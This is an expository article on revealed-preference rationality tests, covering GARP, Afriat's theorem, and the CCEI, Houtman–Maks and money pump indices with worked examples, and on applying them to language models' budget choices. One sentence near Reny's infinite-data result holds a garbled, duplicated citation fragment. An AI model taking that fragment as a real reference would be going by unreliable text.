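# Revealed-preference rationality indices applied to language models

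## How purchases can be tested for consistency with a single utility function

In economics, revealed preference theory infers preferences from purchases. Given a record of what someone bought and at what prices, an economist can test whether one fixed ranking of the options would explain every purchase, and measure how far the record departs from that consistency. Economists have run the test on shoppers, laboratory volunteers, children and animals. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the test to language models by giving budget problems to OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

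A utility function represents this ranking by assigning a number to each possible purchase, with higher numbers for purchases the buyer likes better. A buyer who always chooses the affordable purchase with the highest number is maximising utility. In this literature "rational" means little more than that, so a buyer can be rational without wanting sensible things.

### What a choice reveals

Nobody can observe a utility function. In a 1938 article, the economist Paul Samuelson complained that his colleagues had officially given up on utility, but their work still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". They made assumptions about the shape of people's tastes that he saw little reason to believe, except that they led to plausible-looking market demand. He proposed starting from purchases instead. Someone who buys one bundle of goods when another was available for no more money has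 shown a preference for the bundle they bought.

A bundle x lists an amount of each good, and p lists the prices. The cost of the bundle, p·x, is the sum of each price times the matching amount. With income m, the budget set is every bundle that satisfies p·x ≤ m. If two goods cost 2 and 1 and income is 100, the budget set contains every bundle on or below the straight line from 50 units of the first good alone to 100 units of the second alone.

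Observation t records the prices pₜ and the bundle xₜ that the buyer chose at those prices. The data set consists of all of one buyer's observations. Economists usually take income to be the amount spent, pₜ·xₜ, which assumes the buyer spent all of it. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, concedes that this assumption is sometimes questionable.

The chosen bundle xₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to a bundle y if the buyer could have afforded y, that is, if pₜ·y ≤ pₜ·xₜ. The preference is strict if y cost strictly less, pₜ·y < pₜ·xₜ. If the two bundles cost the same, the buyer may have liked them equally and chosen xₜ arbitrarily. But if y cost less, the buyer could have taken y and spent the difference on a little more of some good. If more is always better, that larger bundle is better than y, and since xₜ was at least as good as the larger bundle, xₜ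 must also be better than y.

If the buyer chose x when y was affordable, and on another day chose y when z was affordable, then x is *indirectly* revealed preferred to z, even if no budget included both x and z.

### From the weak axiom to GARP

Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) applies to pairs of choices. It requires that if x is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then y is never directly revealed preferred to x. In symbols, for any two different chosen bundles xₜ and xₛ, pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ implies pₛ·xₜ > pₛ·xₛ.

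With three or more goods, a buyer can keep to it and still go round in a circle. Take someone with an income of 20 who buys only one kind of fruit at a time:

| Prices of apples, oranges, pears | Purchase | Cost of 10 apples | Cost of 10 oranges | Cost of 10 pears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 10 apples | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10 oranges | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 pears | 10 | 30 | 20 |

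The buyer chose the apples when the oranges were cheaper, the oranges when the pears were cheaper, and the pears when the apples were cheaper. No two of these choices contradict each other, because in every pair of bundles, one was too expensive when the buyer chose the other. Together, though, the choices imply that the buyer prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples, and no utility function can assign numbers to the bundles that match all three preferences.

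Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 with the strong axiom (SARP). A bundle x is revealed preferred to a different bundle y, written x S y, if the buyer chose x when y was affordable. SARP rules out any cycle x₁ S x₂ S … S xₖ S x₁.

The fruit buyer's choices violate SARP, but SARP is too strict for a buyer who is indifferent between bundles. Suppose red and blue pencils both cost 1, and a buyer with 100 to spend each week buys 100 red pencils one week and 100 blue ones the next. Each bundle was affordable when the buyer chose the other, so the choices violate SARP. But someone who cares only about the number of pencils could make these choices.

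The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, allows such ties. The notation x R y means that x is directly revealed preferred to y, and x P y means that the preference is strict. A data set satisfies GARP if it contains no chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ with xₖ P x₁. Equivalently, and more conveniently for computation, pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ whenever xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain. That is, if a chain of choices reveals x preferred to y, the buyer never chose y when x cost strictly less. The pencil buyer satisfies GARP because every link in that circle is a tie, while the fruit buyer violates it.

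With only two goods, the longer chains don't need to be checked. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, cite proofs from 1958 and 2006 that any two-good data set that violates GARP contains a pair of choices that contradict each other (their version of WARP, like GARP, allows ties). Chen and colleagues used two goods throughout, so checking pairs would have been enough for their data.

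### Afriat's theorem

Samuelson and Houthakker both reasoned about a complete demand function, which specifies what a consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. Researchers have only ever had a list of purchases, perhaps 25 or 50 long.

Afriat (1964) took the step to finite lists of purchases in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper that the *International Economic Review* published in 1967. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, credit him as the first to give necessary and sufficient conditions on such a list for utility maximisation. Afriat called his condition cyclical consistency. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Diewert in 1973 and Varian in 1982 made the argument clearer and supplied complete proofs, and Varian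 introduced the name GARP.

A utility function U *rationalizes* a data set if, at every observation t, U(xₜ) ≥ U(y) for each bundle y in that budget set. The theorem then states that for any finite data set the following are equivalent:

- Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalizes the data. (Locally non-satiated means that near any bundle there is always another that the buyer would like better.)
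- The data satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and strictly positive numbers λₜ, one of each per observation, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair s and t. These are the Afriat inequalities.
- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the data.

The theorem needs an assumption such as non-satiation. Without one, any data would pass the test, because a utility function that assigns every bundle the same number makes every choice optimal.

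Assuming that a utility function is concave adds no testable restriction when budget lines are straight. A concave function values a mixture of two bundles at no less than the matching average of their separate values, which is the usual way to express diminishing returns. If any non-satiated utility function fits the purchases, a continuous, increasing and concave one fits them too. Echenique describes this as the best-known implication of the theorem. No finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets can therefore show that a utility maximiser lacks diminishing returns. Assuming smoothness does add a restriction, because a buyer who picks the same bundle at two different price ratios can satisfy GARP, but any utility function that explains the choice has a kink at that bundle (at least where the bundle contains some of every good).

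#### Why a utility maximiser must satisfy GARP

Suppose an increasing function U rationalizes the data. Whenever xₜ R xₛ, the buyer could have bought xₛ but chose xₜ, so U(xₜ) ≥ U(xₛ). Whenever xₜ P xₛ, the earlier argument about spending the change gives U(xₜ) > U(xₛ). Now suppose GARP fails, so that there is a chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ with xₖ P x₁. Then U(x₁) ≥ U(x₂) ≥ … ≥ U(xₖ) > U(x₁), which is impossible, so the data must satisfy GARP.

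#### What the numbers u and λ stand for

The converse, that GARP is sufficient, is the surprising half, and its proof uses the Afriat inequalities. These inequalities can be derived for a buyer with a smooth, concave utility function. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the utility of xₛ is at most the utility of xₜ plus the slope at xₜ times the step from xₜ to xₛ. If xₜ maximises utility within a budget and contains some of each good, the slope in the direction of each good equals that good's price times a common factor λₜ. Otherwise, the buyer could gain by moving money from one good to another. Substituting λₜpₜ for the slope and writing uₜ for the utility of xₜ gives the inequality in the theorem.

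Here uₜ is the buyer's utility at observation t, and λₜ is the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought there. The researcher checks only whether suitable values exist and does not measure them.

#### How the inequalities yield a utility function

Once the numbers exist, an explicit utility function follows from them:

U(x) = the smallest, over all observations t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

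Each observation contributes a plane that rises with the quantity of every good, and more steeply for more expensive goods. The value of U at any point is the height of the lowest plane there. Because U is the minimum of several increasing planes, it is increasing, continuous and concave.

U also explains the purchases, because no bundle that was affordable at observation t has a higher utility than the chosen bundle xₜ. An affordable bundle y satisfies pₜ·y ≤ pₜ·xₜ, so the sheet for observation t has a height of at most uₜ at y. U(y) is the minimum height of all the sheets at y, so it is also at most uₜ. At xₜ, the Afriat inequalities put every sheet at height uₜ or above, so U(xₜ) ≥ uₜ. Therefore U(xₜ) ≥ U(y).

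The remaining step is to find the numbers using only GARP. Dziewulski and colleagues do this layer by layer. They start with the bundles that have no other bundle strictly above them in the chains of revealed preference, and give these a u of 0 and a λ of 1. They then move down, choosing each new u low enough to lie on or below the sheets already in place, and each new λ large enough that the new sheet passes above, or just touches, the earlier values. GARP is used only to guarantee that, at the prices where a bundle was chosen, no other bundle on its layer was cheaper.

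### A data set that passes

Two purchases are enough to illustrate the test. A buyer has an income of 100 each time. At prices (2, 1), the buyer chooses 25 units of the first good and 50 of the second, written (25, 50). At prices (1, 2), the buyer chooses (50, 25). Each bundle costs exactly 100.

Applying the test means pricing each bundle at the other occasion's prices. At (2, 1) the bundle (50, 25) costs 2 × 50 + 25 = 125. At (1, 2) the bundle (25, 50) costs 25 + 2 × 50 = 125. Both costs exceed the budget of 100, so neither bundle was affordable when the buyer chose the other, and neither is revealed preferred to the other. Since there is no chain of revealed preferences that could close, the choices satisfy GARP.

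The theorem promises a utility function, and here one can write it down. Set both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1. The inequalities hold, since each asks only that 0 ≤ 125 − 100. With a and b for the amounts of the two goods, the formula gives

U(a, b) = the smaller of 2a + b − 100 and a + 2b − 100.

Both chosen bundles score 0, and no bundle in either budget set scores higher. A buyer who maximised a different function, the product a × b, would have made the same two purchases.

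The data in this example pass easily because neither bundle was affordable when the buyer chose the other. In a third purchase, the buyer takes (50, 50) at prices (1, 1), again with 100 to spend. The two earlier bundles cost 75 each at these prices, so (50, 50) is strictly revealed preferred to both. GARP would now fail if (50, 50) had been affordable when the buyer made either earlier choice. It cost 150 both times, so the data still pass.

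The layered construction puts the bundle (50, 50) at the top, with u = 0 and λ = 1. Its sheet has a height of 75 − 100 = −25 at each of the other two bundles, so both receive u = −25. Their λ must be large enough to lift their own sheets to at least 0 at (50, 50). That bundle costs 50 more than their budgets, so λ = 25/50 = 0.5 would be enough, but the construction uses its minimum of 1. The utility function becomes the smallest of a + b − 100, 2a + b − 125 and a + 2b − 125. It gives 0 to the new bundle and −25 to the old ones, which agrees with the preferences the purchases revealed.

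### Why economists wanted a test without a formula

The older way to check for utility maximisation was to assume a particular formula for utility, estimate its parameters from the purchases and see how well it fitted. A poor fit could mean either that the buyer was inconsistent or that the buyer was consistent but had tastes described by a different formula, and the statistics could not distinguish the two. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test for consistency, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a formula. A data set that fails GARP therefore rules out every utility function in which more is always better, not just the ones an economist tried.

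Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, a paper about evaluating and training language models, notes that the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is both necessary and sufficient for choices to be consistent with utility maximisation, so if a chooser satisfies it, no further test of the same choices could show a failure to maximise utility. He also sees a practical advantage in the fact that the researcher needs no answer key, since the check compares the chooser's responses only with one another.

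The test requires little computation. A program calculates the cost of every chosen bundle at every set of prices, or 625 costs for 25 choices. It marks the direct preferences, uses a standard routine to find indirect preferences by following chains of direct ones, and looks for a pair of bundles where a chain leads from the first to the second and a strict preference leads back. Demuynck and Hjertstrand trace this procedure to Varian's 1982 paper. Alternatively, a linear programming solver can check whether the Afriat inequalities have a solution.

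The theorem assumes conditions that an experiment can break, most relevantly here that the buyer can purchase any fraction of a good. Dziewulski and colleagues give a counterexample with whole units. A buyer with 3 to spend takes one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). Each time the other good is strictly cheaper, so the choices violate GARP. But if the buyer cares only about the number of items and can never afford two, both purchases are optimal, because the money saved by choosing the cheaper good would be worthless. Polisson and Quah showed in 2013 that a buyer who can also spend on some divisible good, even one the researcher doesn't observe, will satisfy GARP. When an experiment replaces the continuous budget line with a short menu of options, a GARP failure may therefore not show incoherence.

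The finiteness of the data matters less than one might fear. *To Infinity and Beyond*, *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019)

Reny proved in 2015 that GARP remains both necessary and sufficient for purchases to be consistent with a single utility function when there are infinitely many observations. However, the utility function it guarantees lacks some of the convenient properties of the finite case.

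### Who had taken the test before language models

The same mathematics applies to goods other than groceries. Echenique explains that the entries of a bundle can be sums of money received in different states of the world or at different dates. Choosing from a budget line is then a choice about risk or patience. If the entries are payments to oneself and to a stranger, the choice is about generosity.

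Chen and colleagues list studies that have applied such tests to adults' choices about risk, time and sharing in laboratory experiments, to household spending surveys and grocery purchases, and to the choices of children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. A 2025 paper on adults, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, uses both experimental choices and supermarket scanner data.

People often fail the exact test, particularly when it covers many choices. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, applied GARP to an earlier experiment in which 154 subjects each divided a budget among three goods 50 times. Only 20 subjects (13 per cent) satisfied it across all 50 choices. Because GARP tests all the choices together, one careless answer can make a subject fail even if the other 49 are consistent. A pass-or-fail result does not distinguish that subject from one who answered at random.

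## How the indices measure the size of a violation

Economists use several indices to measure how badly a set of purchases violates GARP. The simplest counts the violations. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) traces this approach to papers from 1987 and 1995. A count gives a violation over one cent the same weight as a violation over half the budget. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) instead measures how far the budgets must shrink before every violation disappears. The Houtman–Maks index measures how many of the choices can be kept without any violation, and the money pump index measures how much a trader could earn from the buyer's inconsistency.

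A buyer with 100 to spend on each of two occasions might choose the bundle (40, 20) at prices (2, 1) and the bundle (20, 40) at prices (1, 2). In these two choices, which we call pair A, the buyer takes more of whichever good is more expensive. On each occasion the other bundle would have cost only 80, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, and the pair violates GARP.

### Shrinking the budgets

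The ordinary test infers a preference even when the other bundle would have saved the buyer only a cent. The index that Afriat proposed in 1973 ignores small savings. Pick a number e between 0 and 1, and count xₜ as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if

pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ,

with a strict preference only if the left side is smaller than the right. At e = 0.9, someone who spent 100 reveals a preference only over bundles that would have cost 90 or less. At e = 1 this is the ordinary test. As e falls, comparisons drop out and GARP becomes easier to satisfy, until at e = 0 any data set passes.

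The CCEI is the supremum of the values of e at which the data satisfy GARP, meaning the smallest number that no passing value exceeds. This is usually the largest passing value, but the distinction matters when bundles tie in cost. In pair A, both comparisons hold and contradict each other when 100e is more than 80. At e = 0.80 both become ties, which GARP allows, so the CCEI is 0.80.

If a data set passes GARP at one value of e, it also passes at every lower value, so Andrews computes the index by binary search, checking GARP at each step. For pair A, the trial values would begin with 0.5 (pass), 0.75 (pass), 0.875 (fail), 0.8125 (fail) and 0.78125 (pass), and converge to 0.80. Each check halves the remaining range, so ten checks determine the index to within 0.001.

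An exact calculation is also possible, because the comparisons change only when e crosses one of the ratios pₜ·xₛ / pₜ·xₜ. Twenty-five choices produce at most 600 of these ratios, and a binary search through the sorted list needs about ten GARP checks. Smeulders (2015) shows in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour* that an exact algorithm needs on the order of n² log n steps for n choices.

Smeulders also found a faster way to check GARP. For n choices, Varian's procedure takes on the order of n³ steps with the routine he suggested, while Smeulders's method takes on the order of n². It draws an arrow from each choice to every choice whose bundle was affordable when it was made, then groups choices that can be reached from each other by following the arrows. The data satisfy GARP if and only if no arrow within a group represents a strict preference. Both methods are nearly instantaneous with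 25 choices, but the difference matters for large records of supermarket purchases.

The search can be summed up in a formula. Each link in a cycle of choices has a ratio, which is the cost of the next bundle in the cycle divided by what the buyer actually spent. Once e falls below the largest ratio in the cycle, that link disappears and the cycle is broken. To satisfy GARP, e must be low enough to break every violating cycle, so

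CCEI = the minimum, over all violating cycles, of the largest ratio in the cycle.

The link with the largest ratio is the weakest because the buyer gave up the smallest share of spending there. The CCEI therefore depends on a single link in a single cycle. Although its calculation is undisputed, there is disagreement about how to interpret its value as a measure of the buyer.

### Dropping choices

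In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed an index that leaves the budgets unchanged and uses the largest subset of the choices that satisfies GARP. If this subset contains m of the n choices, the Houtman–Maks index is m/n. The two choices in pair A violate GARP together, but a single choice always satisfies it, so the index for pair A is 1/2.

Some software uses the opposite convention. *Efficiency and Power Indices*, the documentation for the revealed-preference package PrefGraph, defines the index as the share of choices that must be removed, so 0 is the best score. A score of 0.04 in PrefGraph would be 0.96 by the definition above.

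The index is harder to compute than the CCEI because it involves searching subsets of the choices rather than varying a single number. Twenty-five choices have about 33.5 million subsets, and 50 choices have more than 10¹⁵. A program can save time by first trying to remove one choice, then two, then three. With 25 choices there are 25 ways to remove one, 300 ways to remove two and 2,300 ways to remove three, so the search ends quickly for a buyer who made only a few mistakes but takes much longer for one who chose at random.

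With two goods, checking pairs of choices is enough, so the program needs to find the largest group of choices with no contradictory pair. If each choice is a point and a line joins every contradictory pair, the task is to find the largest set of points with no lines between them, which computer scientists call the independent set problem. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, start from the same problem to show that computing the Houtman–Maks index is NP-hard in general. A fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. They also show that, unless fast algorithms exist for all those problems, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the true index.

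These results concern the worst case, and Smeulders points out that special cases may be easier, such as those with few goods. Practical methods have also improved. Dean and Martin rewrote the search as a set-covering problem, for which good algorithms already existed, and Demuynck and Rehbeck published an integer-programming version in 2023. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) describes the solvers for such programs as typically very fast. The theoretical difficulty is unlikely to be an obstacle for a language model that has answered 25 budget questions.

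Varian's index gives each choice its own e and uses the set of values closest to 1 that removes every violation. Smeulders uses these separate values to put the measures in one framework, where the CCEI requires all e values to be equal and the Houtman–Maks index requires each to be 0 or 1.

### Extracting money

A trader who knows a buyer's inconsistent choices in advance can profit from them. In pair A, the trader could buy (40, 20) at prices (1, 2) for 80 and sell it to the buyer at prices (2, 1) for 100. The trader could also buy (20, 40) at prices (2, 1) for 80 and sell it to the buyer at prices (1, 2) for 100. The buyer gets the same bundles at the same prices as before, and the trader makes 40, which is 0.20 of the buyer's total spending of 200.

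Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, published in 2011, turned this profit into an index. Take a cycle of choices x₁, x₂, …, xₖ that violates GARP. Writing xₖ₊₁ for x₁, the money pump index of the cycle is

MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₖ·xₖ].

Each term in the numerator is the amount the buyer would have saved by taking the next bundle in the cycle instead. In every cycle that violates GARP, no term is negative and at least one is positive, so the index is above 0.

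The trader in this story is fictional. Economists disagree about whether real traders drive inconsistent buyers out of the market, and Echenique and colleagues take no side. They use the profit only as a measure in units people understand. In *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) give another reason to take this measure seriously. They connect the amount a trader can pump from a buyer to how far the buyer falls short of maximising utility.

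Dean and Martin's minimum cost index is the lowest total cost of removing individual revealed preferences until no violation remains. The cost of removing a preference is the saving the buyer passed up.

Echenique and colleagues applied the money pump index to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households. Of these households, 396 violated GARP, but the typical index was only about 6 per cent of food spending. That is $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213.

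Echenique and colleagues then asked whether errors in the recorded prices could explain violations of this size. Suppose a household's purchases x₁ and x₂ were consistent at the true prices q₁ and q₂, and an extra dollar would have given the household the same extra utility each time. The Afriat inequalities then imply that (q₁ − q₂)·(x₁ − x₂) is at most zero, so there is no money to pump at the true prices. Any positive amount at the recorded prices must come from the recording errors. If these errors follow a normal distribution with a known variance, a researcher can calculate how large an amount they would plausibly produce and compare it with the observed one. They could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational and the prices mismeasured.

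This is weaker evidence for rationality than it may sound. The test rejects too rarely because it compares the observed amount with an upper bound on what the errors would produce. In an experiment, the prices are known exactly, so any error has to be in the choices. The same test can handle errors in choices, but it would still need to assume that an extra dollar is worth the same on every occasion, which is harder to defend when the experimenter changes prices sharply between rounds.

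### Where the CCEI and the money pump index disagree

In pair A, both links of the cycle involve the same saving, and both indices put the violation at 20 per cent of spending. In pair B, the buyer takes (80, 20) at prices (1, 1) and (20, 75) at prices (0.5, 1.2), again spending 100 each time. At the first prices, (20, 75) would have cost 95, a saving of 5. At the second, (80, 20) would have cost 40 + 24 = 64, a saving of 36.

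The bundle (20, 75) costs 95 at prices (1, 1), so cutting the budgets of 100 by more than 5 per cent makes it unaffordable and breaks this cycle. The CCEI is therefore 0.95. It depends only on the smaller saving, so the saving of 36 does not affect it. The money pump index adds the two savings and divides by total spending, which gives (5 + 36)/200 = 0.205. Pair B is a much smaller violation than pair A by the CCEI, but a slightly larger one by the money pump index. The Houtman–Maks index is 1/2 for both.

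When there is only one cycle, both indices can be calculated from the saving at each link as a share of what the buyer spent there. The money pump index is the average of these shares, weighted by spending, and 1 − CCEI is the smallest share. The money pump index therefore can't be below 1 − CCEI, and the two are equal only if every share is the same. Longer cycles are more likely to include one small share among several large ones, so Echenique and colleagues expected the two measures to diverge more on long cycles. Their household data confirmed this.

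### Adding choices that cause no trouble

The examples so far have only two choices, but a typical experiment has 25. Suppose the buyer of pair A makes 23 more choices, all at prices (1, 1), and takes (50, 50) every time. (A real experiment would vary the prices, but repetition keeps the arithmetic short.) Each bundle in pair A costs 60 at these prices, so (50, 50) is revealed preferred to both. But (50, 50) costs 150 at each of pair A's prices, more than the buyer spent, so neither bundle in pair A is revealed preferred to (50, 50), and the 23 choices add no violation.

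The Houtman–Maks index rises from 1/2 to 24/25, or 0.96, because dropping either choice in pair A leaves 24 that satisfy GARP. The CCEI stays at 0.80 because breaking the one bad cycle still requires the same budget cut. The money pump index stays at 0.20 because its denominator includes only spending within the cycle. Dividing the trader's profit of 40 by all 2,500 that the buyer spent would give 0.016.

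A Houtman–Maks score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of choices. Any violation among 25 choices puts the score at 0.96 or below, however little money was involved. A buyer who makes tiny errors in many rounds can have a low Houtman–Maks index and a CCEI above 0.99, while a buyer with one large contradiction can have a high Houtman–Maks index and a low CCEI.

### When the CCEI is 1 and GARP fails

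A CCEI of 1 does not guarantee that the data satisfy GARP. In pair C, the buyer chooses (50, 50) at prices (1, 1) and (10, 90) at prices (0.1, 1.1). Each bundle costs 100 at the prices where it is chosen. At the first prices, (10, 90) also costs 100, so (50, 50) is revealed preferred to it, though not strictly. At the second prices, (50, 50) would have cost only 60, so (10, 90) is strictly revealed preferred to (50, 50), and the two relations together violate GARP.

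For any e below 1, the first comparison disappears because (10, 90) costs more than the reduced budget. The data therefore pass at every value of e below 1 and fail only at 1. The CCEI is the supremum of the passing values, so it equals 1, even though the buyer passed up a saving of 40 per cent in the second round. The money pump index is (0 + 40)/200 = 0.20, the same as for pair A.

| Choices | CCEI | Money pump index | Houtman–Maks index |
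|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1/2 |
| Pair A with 23 consistent choices | 0.80 | 0.20 | 24/25 |
| Pair B | 0.95 | 0.205 | 1/2 |
| Pair C | 1 | 0.20 | 1/2 |

Echenique and colleagues constructed a more extreme case with three choices. Two links in the cycle are ties, so the CCEI is 1. In one version, the buyer spends 0.1 at each tie and 1 at the third link, where buying the next bundle instead would have saved 0.99. The money pump index is 0.99/1.2, or about 0.83, and it approaches 1 as the numbers become more lopsided.

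The money pump index has a corresponding weakness because it can jump near ties. Suppose the buyer in pair C had moved slightly along the second budget line, to roughly (9, 90.09). That bundle costs 99.09 at prices (1, 1), which gives a CCEI of 0.991 and a money pump index of about 0.20. If the buyer had moved the other way, to roughly (11, 89.91), the bundle would be just unaffordable at prices (1, 1). There would be no violation, so the money pump index would fall from about 0.20 to 0, while the CCEI would only rise from 0.991 to 1. Andrews, who wants to use such a score in training models, prefers the CCEI partly because it changes continuously with the choices.

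He also proves a lemma that says when the problem in pair C can be ignored. It has three assumptions:

- The prices in each round are drawn independently of the other rounds, from a distribution with a density (so that no exact price has a positive probability).
- Each choice depends only on the prices and income in its own round, and income is either fixed or drawn independently of the prices.
- The chooser always spends the whole budget.

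Under these assumptions, with probability one, the CCEI equals 1 if and only if the data satisfy GARP.

The proof uses the fact that the CCEI can fail to detect a violation only if there is an exact tie, meaning that some bundle costs exactly the budget at another round's prices. With two goods, the price pairs at which a given bundle costs exactly 100 form a straight line. If the other round's prices have a density and are independent of the bundle, they fall on this line with probability zero. A tie could occur in any of the 600 ordered pairs of 25 choices, but the total probability is still zero. Without ties, every link in a violating cycle has a ratio below 1, so the largest ratio is also below 1, and the CCEI can't exceed it.

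Experiments with language models can easily break these assumptions. Prices rounded to whole numbers or one decimal place, as all the prices in pair C are, have no density, so ties can occur with positive probability. The second assumption fails if the model's context includes other rounds when it chooses. The two budget lines of pair C cross at the bundle (10, 90), and a chooser who knows both sets of prices can choose that point by calculation or habit. A single-turn format puts all the budgets in one prompt, and a multi-turn format keeps the earlier dialogue in context, so neither ensures that a choice depends only on its own round. A separate conversation for each budget would ensure this, provided the model also spends its whole budget.

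Murphy and Banerjee (2014), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, call it a "cost efficient violation" when choices violate the axioms but the CCEI is 1. In three of the four human-subject studies they reviewed, these cases made up the majority of all violations. They recommend designing experiments to make such cases rarer or impossible. For existing data, a simple safeguard is to report the result of the exact GARP test alongside the CCEI.

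### Averaging over many cycles

The CCEI and the Houtman–Maks index each give one number for a whole data set. The money pump index gives one number for each cycle that violates GARP, so a researcher has to decide how to combine them. Echenique and colleagues use the mean or the median.

Kader works through an example with three purchases of three goods:

| Purchase | Prices | Bundle | Spending |
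|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 2) | 11 |
| 2 | (2, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | 9 |
| 3 | (2, 4, 3) | (1, 1, 3) | 15 |

Purchases 1 and 2 contradict each other, with savings of 3 and 2, so their money pump index is 5/20 = 0.25. Purchases 2 and 3 also contradict each other, with savings of 1 and 2 and an index of 3/24 = 0.125. A third cycle runs from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, with savings of 3, 1 and 3 and an index of 7/35 = 0.20. The mean of the three indices is about 0.192 and the median is 0.20. The first two links of the third cycle also belong to the two-purchase cycles, but the third cycle counts as much as each of them in the mean.

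The other two indices need no averaging here. The cycle between purchases 1 and 2 is the hardest to break, with ratios of 8/11 and 7/9, so the CCEI is 7/9, or about 0.78. Dropping purchase 2 removes all three cycles, so the Houtman–Maks index is 2/3.

Averaging is difficult because the number of possible cycles grows very quickly with the number of choices. The number of possible cycles of length j among n choices is the number of ways to pick j of them and arrange them in a circle. Summed over all lengths, this gives about 1.8 × 10²⁴ possible cycles for 25 choices and about 4.4 × 10²⁵ for the 26 choices that Echenique and colleagues had for each household. Most of these cycles don't violate GARP, but no program could list them all in a practical amount of time. Echenique and colleagues therefore examined only cycles of two, three or four choices, of which there are 95,225 for 26 choices.

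In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a response with the same title as the original paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) showed that computing the mean or median over all cycles is NP-hard. They proposed using the largest and smallest values instead, which can be computed in polynomial time. These values describe the most and least severe cycles, and the mean lies between them.

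The range between the smallest and largest index can be wide. Kader calculated both for the 396 households that violated GARP, and the smallest averaged 0.034 and the largest 0.094. The two were equal for 75 households, so the mean is known exactly for those, but for the others the typical severity is uncertain within the bounds.

Kader's own solution estimates the mean by sampling. The program puts the choices in a random order, such as 1, 2, 3. It takes every unbroken stretch of this order and closes it into a cycle by returning from the last choice to the first, which gives 1→2→1, 2→3→2 and 1→2→3→1. It also makes a cycle from each pair of choices that are not neighbours in the order, here 1→3→1. With n choices, each order yields (n − 1)² cycles, or 576 for 25 choices. The program discards the cycles that don't violate GARP and computes the money pump index of each remaining cycle.

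A plain average of these values would be biased, because short cycles appear in more orders than long ones. Kader calculates how often a cycle of each length appears across all possible orders and divides the cycle's weight by that number. He proves that the weighted average over every order equals the mean over all violating cycles, and that the average over a random sample of orders converges to the same value as the sample grows. The work needed for K orders grows like Kn². This is consistent with the hardness result, because the estimate is approximate and its accuracy depends on the data. If a data set had only very long violating cycles, a random order would rarely contain one, and the program might need an impractical number of samples.

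In the supermarket data, most violations involve few choices, and about 1,230 random orders per household were enough on average. Kader estimated a mean index of 0.0607 across the violating households, against 0.0610 using only cycles of up to four choices, the shortcut Echenique and colleagues adopted in 2011. The shortcut therefore made almost no difference on that data. With the two-good budgets common in experiments, every GARP failure includes at least one two-choice cycle, so every random order would contain a violation for Kader's method to use.

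## How to read a score: test power, thresholds and the dispute over the CCEI

A good score on any of these indices means little if the budgets made a bad score unlikely. For example, a test might have only two rounds, with the prices of pair A, (2, 1) and then (1, 2), and an income of 100 each time. The two budget lines cross at 33⅓ units of each good.

GARP fails here only if each chosen bundle would have cost less than 100 in the other round. On the first line, bundles with more than 33⅓ units of the first good meet this condition. The line covers every amount from 0 to 50, so these bundles make up a third of it. By symmetry, so do a third of the bundles on the other line. Someone who picks a point uniformly at random on each line therefore violates GARP with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Eight out of nine such choosers pass, although they aren't maximising anything.

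The random choosers' CCEI looks just as good. Among those who violate GARP, each bundle's cost in the other round is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100. The larger of the two costs averages about 83, so their CCEI averages about 0.83. All the others score 1, so the overall average is 0.98.

### Random choosers as a benchmark

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed judging a test by how often it rejects random choices. A program draws a point uniformly from each budget line in the experiment, checks whether the resulting data set satisfies GARP, and repeats this many times. The power of the test is the share of simulated data sets that violate GARP. For the two budgets above, it is only 11 per cent.

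More rounds raise the power quickly. Suppose the same two budgets come up 12 times each. The choices violate GARP if at least one on each line falls in the critical third. The chance that all 12 choices on one line miss that third is (2/3)¹², or about 0.008, so the power is (1 − 0.008)², or about 98 per cent. With 25 budgets at varied prices, Chen and colleagues found that 99.9 per cent of simulated choosers violated GARP.

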